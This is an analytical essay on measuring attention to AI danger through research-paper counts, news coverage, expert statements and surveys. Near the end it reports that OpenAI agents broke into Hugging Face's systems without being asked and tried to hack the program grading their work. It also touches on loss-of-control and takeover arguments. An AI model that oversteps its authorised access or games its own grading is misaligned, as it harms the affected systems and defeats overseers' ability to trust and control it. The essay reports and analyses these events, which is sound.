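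The 2% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of research that meets ETO's definition of AI safety, which is only loosely related to AI danger. ETO's *How we define AI safety* deliberately defines the field broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few bad side effects. A paper on a classifier that misreads blurred photographs would qualify. Research agendas ordinarily do not, so "Concrete Problems" might be excluded, as might an article on how AI could eventually destabilise governments.

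Pooling six years also hides the trend. The number of safety articles more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, rising by 315%. AI research as a whole "more than doubled" over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The yearly share of safety articles therefore almost certainly rose, perhaps by as much as a factor of two.

ETO's later *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, again about 2% of all AI articles. The unchanged share is weak evidence of a plateau, because the two estimates overlap in five of their six years. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies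 about two million AI articles. Together, these totals imply a safety share of just under 3%. ETO revised its database before this update, so the apparent rise from 2% may not be real.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a longer yearly series. It uses keywords to count "responsible AI" papers, meaning those on privacy, fairness, transparency, or security and safety, at six conferences. The number grew from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. But the four general conferences among the six grew too, and responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of their papers since 2019, except at AAAI, where the share fell from about 13% in 2024.

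Narrower definitions give very different results. Another LessWrong post from 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers 55,794 papers from three of the same four conferences. It counts work on understanding, aligning and securing advanced AI, but leaves out fairness and most work on ordinary reliability. Silva uses nearly the same definition.

| Count | What it includes | Where | Earlier share | Later share |
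|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and more | AI articles with English titles or abstracts | About 2% (2017–2022) | About 2% (2018–2023) |
| Stanford HAI | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | About 8% (2019) | About 8% (2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Understanding, aligning and securing advanced AI | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 0.3% (2019) | 6.1% (2025) |
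| Silva | Nearly the same as the row above | Ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |

The broad share stayed flat while the narrow share grew about eighteenfold over the same six years, at largely the same conferences. Both could be true if work on advanced AI displaced older kinds of responsible-AI research, but differences in method probably explain some of the gap. Silva's safety and ethics papers together made up 10.6% of the 2025 papers at machine-learning and language conferences, a higher share than Stanford's supposedly broader category had at the general conferences. Either Stanford's keywords miss many relevant papers or Silva's classifier includes too many irrelevant ones.

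The two studies can be compared more directly on the papers they share. Silva found 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety under a definition that includes robustness and verification. Silva's classifier labelled 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability research, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics.

The narrow counts are more relevant to Sinick's claim about AI danger, but they may overstate growth. The LessWrong count has nine safety papers in its earliest year, so if the classifier missed another nine, the growth since then would be half as large. Silva took the definition of safety from AI companies' recent safety frameworks and research agendas, so older papers with different vocabulary may be harder to recognise. The two narrow counts also don't confirm each other much, because they use almost the same categories and both rely on versions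 of the same language model, DeepSeek.

None of this could plausibly explain the whole rise. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, the number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370 in the LessWrong count and from 160 to 580 in Silva's. Their share in the LessWrong count reached 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The 2024 jump came a year or so after ChatGPT's release, about as long as it takes to do a study and get it through review, and much of the new work was on attacking or constraining chat models. This timing supports the explanation that more capable AI drove the attention.

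The LessWrong count is also the best evidence that awareness has spread beyond a small circle. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside specialist safety organisations.

### Why a paper is not a check

A published paper is fairly strong evidence of attention, since its authors probably spent months on the topic and reviewers thought it worth publishing. It is weaker evidence of concern. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew out of safety research, and companies then adopted it as a standard way to make chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Someone who makes RLHF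 slightly more efficient adds to the total but may not have thought about AI danger.

The counts are even weaker evidence of risk-checking. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 761 were mainly about interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and these could include work on toy models that nobody would deploy. Only 11 were mainly about testing models for dangerous capabilities, and 13 about auditing or outside evaluation. Fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar neglect of what happens after release. Only 4% of papers from companies and 6% from universities dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use.

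The exact number of papers on tests of dangerous capabilities is uncertain. The LessWrong count includes 55 from three conferences, while Silva's includes 11 from ten. The LessWrong count covers more years, but that may not explain a fivefold difference.

Conference proceedings may contain few papers on risk-checking even when much of it takes place. Companies often describe their tests in reports released with a new model or keep the results private, and neither appears in the proceedings. Conferences also select for novelty, so a team that competently ran last year's tests on this year's model would have a hard time getting a paper accepted, even though risk-checking requires exactly this kind of work.

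## News coverage of AI danger and how it is measured

Few ministers or company directors read conference papers, but most follow the news, so news coverage is a better guide to how often warnings about AI reach people outside the field. Researchers mostly measure either the tone of the articles or the number that mention a particular fear. The two kinds of study often seem to contradict each other, because an article with a positive tone can still mention a danger.

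### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tracked specific fears over the longest period. They collected everything *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million articles, and picked out the little over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was about the future of AI and to tick any hopes and fears it expressed from a fixed list. One fear on the list was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, as they do with Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

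Coverage of AI declined from 1987 to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. This share measures attention to one kind of AI danger, and its rise supports Sinick's view that the danger had become more salient by the time he wrote.

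The share had tripled from a very low level, though. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, so someone who read the whole newspaper would have come across the idea about once every seven weeks on average. Some of the 231 are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the matches were wrong. Requiring two workers to tick the fear removed the errors but also lost 41% of the correct matches.

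They did not know what caused the rise after 2009. Interest in neural networks was reviving at the time, and the newspaper had run a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that reported on the meeting. If the story helped to start the rise, then some of the attention came from researchers raising the alarm, not just from better AI.

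A single newspaper may represent only its own readers. To check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' answers and ran it on posts about AI written on the online forum Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Mentions of losing control of AI rose there in much the same way.

### Why studies disagree about tone

Some people in AI blame the press, and especially its use of pictures from *The Terminator*, for public worry about AI. *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020) used Google's automatic sentiment tool, which scores how positive or negative a text is, to test the idea that coverage is negative. It found no support for that idea in news from 1956 to 2018.

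*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) contrasts that result with Nguyen and Hekman's finding that the tone of coverage grew gradually more negative during the 2010s. Nguyen and Hekman studied 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and Gizmodo, and scored each by how close its vocabulary was to a list of positive and negative words. For generative AI, which produces text and images, *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) classed 66% of 24,827 articles from 2018 to 2023 as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative. However, *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper on why people hold back from using generative AI, cites a large study of headlines around the world in which negative headlines outnumbered positive ones.

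The choice of outlets explains part of the disagreement. Xian and colleagues' collection includes 3,076 items from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and only 128 from *The New York Times*. Companies are unlikely to dwell on the drawbacks of products they are announcing. Nguyen and Hekman's sample had no press releases, but its two newspapers were still slightly more negative than its two technology publications. Politics may matter as well. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes a comparison of more than 7,500 articles, published between May 2019 and May 2021, that linked how liberal and conservative American outlets wrote about AI to their ideology.

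Another reason is that headlines and full articles can differ. An editor may base the headline of a mild article on its one alarming sentence, so a study of headlines will tend to find more alarm than a study of whole articles.

The tone of an article is a poor measure of the danger it describes. Xian and colleagues used sentiment software trained on tweets. A sober report that some scientists expect AI to kill everyone could easily be rated neutral, while an irritable review complaining that a chatbot gets train times wrong would be rated negative. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture whether a writer is optimistic about the future.

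Even a study of which risks articles mention may leave out the most serious ones. Nguyen and Hekman also searched their articles for references to four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks and disinformation. More than half mentioned at least one. Loss of control was not among the four, so their results cannot show whether press attention to it was growing.

The tone of coverage hardly matters for Sinick's argument, because a reader can learn about a danger from a mostly enthusiastic article. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but were generally more specific about the risks. Such an article might well get a positive sentiment score, even though the reader would remember the warning.

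### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the world's most-visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program labelled the sentences that mentioned AI by the kinds of situation they described. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. The researchers then chose the labels related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime, and counted the articles with at least one of them.

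Their figures are detailed enough to separate the volume of coverage from the attention share. The totals in the first two rows below are approximate because they are calculated from monthly averages and rounded percentages.

| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 790 | 5,050 | 6.4 times |
| Articles with danger language | 300 | 2,260 | 7.6 times |
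| Share with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 times |
| Articles mentioning AGI | 15 | 100 | 6.7 times |
| Share mentioning AGI | About 1.9% | About 1.9% | None |

(The summary at the start of the paper gives the growth in coverage as tenfold, but the article counts show a little over sixfold.)

If the share of articles with danger language had stayed at 37.7%, their number would still have grown more than sixfold, so almost all of the growth came from the increase in articles about AI in general. The share for AGI, which is closer to what worried Sinick, did not grow.

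The share of sentences with danger language understates one change and overstates another. Two of the researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In many of the others, AI was helping to prevent harm, or the danger was unclear. Danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels. Together, these figures suggest that the press presented AI as a danger about two and a half times as often in the later period, relative to everything else in its sentences about AI.

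However, much of this was about fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from about 15% to 29%. A vague reference to "the dangers of AI" might mean extinction or fake photographs, and it gives a reader little idea of what anyone should check.

### The share for existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the data needed to calculate an attention share for existential risk itself. The study covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported negative effects of AI, summarised each effect and sorted the summaries into categories. The existential risk category included human extinction, loss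 of control leading to war, and AI systems that act against human interests.

Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, about 1,180 (7.24%) reported an existential risk. That is about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harm, and privacy violations and discrimination each appeared in about 13%.

The 2.8% figure is approximate. Allaham and colleagues kept categories even if the model missed up to 30% of the cases that human readers had found. In some of these categories, human readers disagreed with more than a third of the model's matches. These two kinds of error push the share in opposite directions, so the true figure is probably close to 2.8%, but a change to 3.2% in a later study would mean little. The figure also combines almost three years of coverage, so it cannot show whether the share was rising.

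News coverage data also does not show what the most influential people were reading. Because of paywalls and missing pages, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26% of the articles they wanted. Ryazanov and colleagues deliberately left out subscription sites, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The older studies relied heavily on such newspapers, which officials and executives are more likely to read. Comparing an early figure with a recent one may therefore mean comparing what an elite read in 2010 with what the general public read in 2023.

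Among articles reporting harms, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of those from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in both, and lowest in Africa.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, the differences between left and right are harder to interpret. Among American articles reporting harms, 43% of those from right-biased outlets and 36% of those from left-biased ones described the malicious use of AI, but they described different kinds of misuse. The articles on the right included complaints about a government making AI "woke". Those on the left were about AI spreading far-right propaganda, and very few mentioned terrorists getting help with biological weapons.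 The 43% is therefore a poor measure of attention to catastrophic misuse.

### What a keyword search misses

The simplest way to count articles about AI danger is to search a newspaper archive for a phrase. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched Nexis, a large news database, on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with AI. She found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. About 200 were from British newspapers, the first in 2007. Together, British newspapers had therefore published about one a month on average, although the articles became much more frequent towards the end.

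Like word frequencies in books, these counts do not measure shares of attention, and the total number of articles about AI was also growing quickly. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of news from 1991 to 2018 in which about 40% of all mentions of AI came from the final year.

A match is also not necessarily a warning. The British article from 2007 was about a television series by the physicist Michio Kaku, and its tone was mostly one of excitement about what science would soon make possible. When Cambridge academics set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Their readers learned that serious people were worried about AI, which made the danger more salient, but the joke may not have made those readers more concerned.

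The search can also miss articles that describe the danger without using the phrase "existential risk". The best-known warning of 2023, signed by hundreds of executives and academics, called for the world to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". A newspaper could quote it in full without printing "existential risk". The search would also miss coverage of Stephen Hawking's earlier remark that AI could spell the end of the human race, unless the journalist added the phrase.

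Older articles are much harder to find. To extend their study back to the Dartmouth workshop, Fast and Horvitz searched *The New York Times*'s short article summaries from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 mentioned AI, and the first was from 1977, twenty-one years after the workshop. The search may have missed earlier coverage because journalists in the 1950s and 1960s usually wrote about "thinking machines", "electronic brains" or simply computers. A search for "artificial intelligence" would not match the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", which reported Norbert Wiener's views, or the title of *Fortune*'s "Will the computer outwit man".

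Adding "robot" to the search does not solve this. Fast and Horvitz found 247 summaries that mentioned robots, but those from the 1950s were mostly about weapons, such as a guided missile that the newspaper called "the almost human robot of the skies", and many from the 1960s and 1970s were about spacecraft. The broader search therefore adds many articles unrelated to machine intelligence and still misses the ones about electronic brains.

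A fair count for the early decades would need a list of the terms journalists used in each period, and someone to read a sample of the matches. The same terms would have to be used for both the numerator and the denominator of the attention share. If a search misses half of the articles about danger and half of the others, the share is still correct. The share can be wrong if articles about danger use different words from the others, which is likely because a writer who wanted to frighten people in 1960 had more reason to say "thinking machine" than one describing a payroll computer.

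So the low counts before 1977 are very weak evidence that AI danger was barely salient in 1956. Sinick may still have been right, but nobody seems to have done the search that would show it.

### The news in 2026

Studies of news content usually appear a year or more after the news they cover, so there is little evidence for 2026 yet. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by CARMA, a company that monitors the media for businesses, analyses 6,006 articles published between January and June in 500 leading outlets across 45 national markets, with special attention to military AI, a backlash among young people, and chief executives' influence on how people see AI. That is about two articles per outlet per month. Just after ChatGPT's launch, 18 websites had published more than 800 such articles a month, so CARMA must have taken a small sample, and its total cannot show whether coverage had grown.

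Attention to the most extreme danger seems to have increased greatly in the autumn. Bonilla (2026) reports in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that fears about AI were the top story on the evening news of all three big American broadcast networks in mid-September. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that accuses the media of left-wing bias. He accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" and thought CBS had been more balanced. He had a motive to exaggerate how alarmist the broadcasts were, but much less reason to lie about which story came first.

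Within days, journalists were reporting on the coverage itself. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of the American public radio programme On the Media, described a "feverish debate" in which AI researchers warned that their technology could kill everyone. Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the reporting gave people too few answers.

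These three items come from a couple of weeks and are not a measurement of coverage. No count of articles for the summer or autumn of 2026 seems to have been published yet, so it is unclear whether existential risk now takes up much more than the 2.8% of AI coverage it had in 2022 to 2024. All other AI news may have grown just as fast.

One way around the problem of volume is to count the nights each year on which AI danger led the evening news. A newspaper's website can publish any number of articles, but a broadcast has only one lead story a night, so the count would show how AI danger ranked against wars, elections and the economy.

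## Expert statements and expert surveys

Television news programmes led with AI danger in mid-September 2026, after leaders of several of the largest AI companies said publicly on Saturday 12 September that the industry should slow down. Such statements show what some prominent people will endorse publicly. A survey, in which researchers put the same questions to a defined group, comes closer to showing what the whole group believes. Statements and surveys give different pictures of how experts' concern has changed.

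### Statements from 2009 to 2025

The panel that Eric Horvitz co-chaired at Asilomar in 2009 was fairly reassuring. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had set it up to consider the long-term future of AI. The panellists' interim report expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, similar to what Michie had recommended in 1973.

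In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Its thousands of signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction or commit signatories to giving anything up.

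The institute's March 2023 letter was far more demanding. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks who had once thought AI researchers had more pressing problems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

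All three did sign a statement two months later from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It is a single sentence, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could agree with that while thinking extinction very unlikely or having no idea what to do about it, and the company heads could sign it and continue building AI.

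In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could do so safely, and strong public support. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist. The heads of the leading companies again did not sign.

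### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 people working at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). (Stan (2026) reported an earlier count of 1,134 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.) They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not say that anyone should slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

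Individual warnings became much blunter in early September 2026. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that a researcher had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 10 September that Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

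Two days later Amodei published an essay, and other leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) recorded the order of events on the Saturday in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and Huamani (2026) collected the main positions four days later in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. All times below are US Eastern.

| Who | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September, 10 a.m. | AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly |
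| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12.30 p.m. | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier"; progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | By 16 September | Welcomed "deliberate pacing", but a handful of companies must not control it |
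| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | By 16 September | Shared the aim of safety, but thought that treating models like people added to the risk |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | By 16 September | Each company should make its own models safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | By 16 September | Market forces suffice; no new laws or regulations |

Nobody in the table called for a halt. Berkowitz said the first four men's companies had endorsed a slower pace, but that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Musk's three words and Hassabis's remark about details leave plenty of room for disagreement.

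Only Amodei set out a plan on the day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first step is for each frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI had done so by the following week. The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. For legal reasons, such an agreement would need government help. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei accepted that without this step, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

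Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

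Amodei's explanation of why he had not wanted a pause in 2023 resembles McCarthy's reason for waiting in 1972. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Unlike McCarthy, Amodei could say what had changed: models now acted as agents, and could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He had signed the extinction statement in 2023, so he had accepted the danger years before he came to believe that extra time would be useful.

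Zuckerberg objected to the remedy. He argued that companies already had an incentive to make their models safe and faced "significant liability" if they did not. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reported that plaintiffs soon used this argument in a lawsuit against four of his rivals. Huang had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. He wrote that if they did not, their call for a slowdown was either a bid for regulations that favoured them or an election-season stunt.

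### Asking for a number

Surveys of experts mostly ask how probable a disaster is. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups this question in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group, has run surveys in four separate years, writing to researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the largest published wave. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers used the Delphi method, in which panel members see the others' answers and can then revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a standing panel that answered in May and June 2026.

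| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (31% of those invited) | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors (21%) | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors (17%) | The same | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors (15%) | The same | Median 5% |
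| MIT, 2026 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks, with no new safety measures | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A panel of AI experts | AI directly causing the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The first four rows are historical, since they all date from before AI agents could do much useful work. AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

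Much of the variation comes from who received the questions. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is an average over groups that disagreed sharply. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, while the 29 respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%. The conference-goers were also more than twice as likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even larger gap, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before a Harvard event about the danger began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The questions differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not a random sample.

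AI Impacts has the best defence against this problem. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published at six venues, about 20,000 people. It offered payment and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so the result does not depend on safety enthusiasts. However, this also means that much of the support for the 5% figure comes from people who had barely considered the question.

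Wording affects answers even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave its respondents one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% when the question asked about the chance of future AI advances causing it, and 10% when it asked about the chance of humans' inability to control AI causing it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a vivid example to mind. The change in wording doubled the median, a larger change than the series shows over seven years.

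The choice of average also matters. For the first of those questions, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who analysed the 2023 survey, also reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

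Surveys define "catastrophe" differently. MIT's definition covers any of the following: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (less than Hurricane Katrina caused), or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths. Its experts put the chance of reaching that by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress, which is compatible with MIT's much higher figures because the thresholds differ. When the institute asked about an AI event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, the experts' median estimate was 62% by 2050.

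An estimate of the danger also depends on what people are expected to do about it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November follow-up that proposes principles for legislation, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since careful training and testing can change the odds. MIT's researchers allowed for this by asking every question twice, once assuming practical, affordable safety measures. With those measures in place, the average estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for only five of the 24 risks, but above 5% for all of them. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before a huge one happened. Those respondents already assumed that attention would bring better checks, so their answers are not independent evidence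 that it will.

The most informative result for Sinick's argument is probably that researchers' median estimate of the chance of the worst outcome stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023. News coverage of AI danger increased enormously in that time, and ChatGPT came out eleven months before the 2023 survey, but concern did not visibly increase by this measure. The median can hide changes among people well above or below it, though, and respondents may use 5% simply to mean "unlikely but possible".

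The share of researchers who told AI Impacts that society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 2022 survey took place that summer, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT's release in November. Safety work had become more practical after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and researchers may have supported it more for that reason, without thinking disaster any more likely.

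Opinion may have shifted again in 2026. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. But "slowing or stopping" covers both Altman's position and a ban, and a question about policy does not measure whether estimates of the danger have risen.

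### Half of the field, in 1972 and 2023

In Michie's poll from the early 1970s, about half of those who answered thought the risk of a machine takeover was more than negligible. In 2023, about half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, on the question that produced the highest share. These similar shares do not establish that concern among researchers was unchanged after fifty years, because the questions covered different outcomes and used different thresholds.

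Comparing the two surveys can't show that concern has risen. Michie asked only British and American computer scientists, whereas AI Impacts wrote to authors all over the world, in a much larger field. The questions also differed, since a takeover need not kill anyone, and AI can cause extinction without taking over, for example by helping somebody build a weapon. The biggest difference is in the answer scales, because nobody can now find out what Michie's respondents meant by "negligible". If they meant anything below 10%, the two results are about the same. If they meant anything below 1%, concern has probably risen, because at least half of the 2023 respondents gave 5% or more.

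Even so, the two surveys refute the claim, still common in the 2010s, that nobody who worked on AI was worried.

### Why signatures can multiply while opinion stands still

A list of signatures doesn't measure what share of a group agrees with a statement. The 1,171 employees who signed in July 2026 were a small fraction of their companies' staff, but those who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who never saw the text. A thousand more signatures could mean that opinion had changed, or only that the organisers had sent more emails.

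Organisers also word statements to attract signatures. The three company heads who avoided the pause letter in March 2023 signed the extinction statement in May, and they probably had not all changed their minds in nine weeks. Survey designers try to avoid wording that pushes people towards an answer, while people drafting a statement look for wording that most of the people they want to sign will accept.

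Statements can also lead people to voice opinions they already held. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet for years if she thinks her colleagues would find that odd. Once she sees a thousand of their names on a statement, it is much easier for her to speak up. The same is true of company leaders. Altman could agree with Amodei in public at 12.30 p.m. partly because Amodei and Musk had already spoken.

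This makes statements better evidence of attention than of concern. The events of September 2026 clearly show that the people running the largest AI companies were paying attention to the danger, as Sinick expected. They are poor evidence of how much more worried those people had become, because Amodei had worked on AI risks since 2016 and Musk said he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

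### The sceptics' reasons

One objection is that machines will not want to take over. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can choose the objectives of the systems they build. McCarthy told Michie much the same in 1972. The usual reply is Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence for that reply, and their attempt on the grading program closely resembles McCarthy's reward-button example. But nobody was hurt, so the incident does not show that such behaviour would end in extinction.

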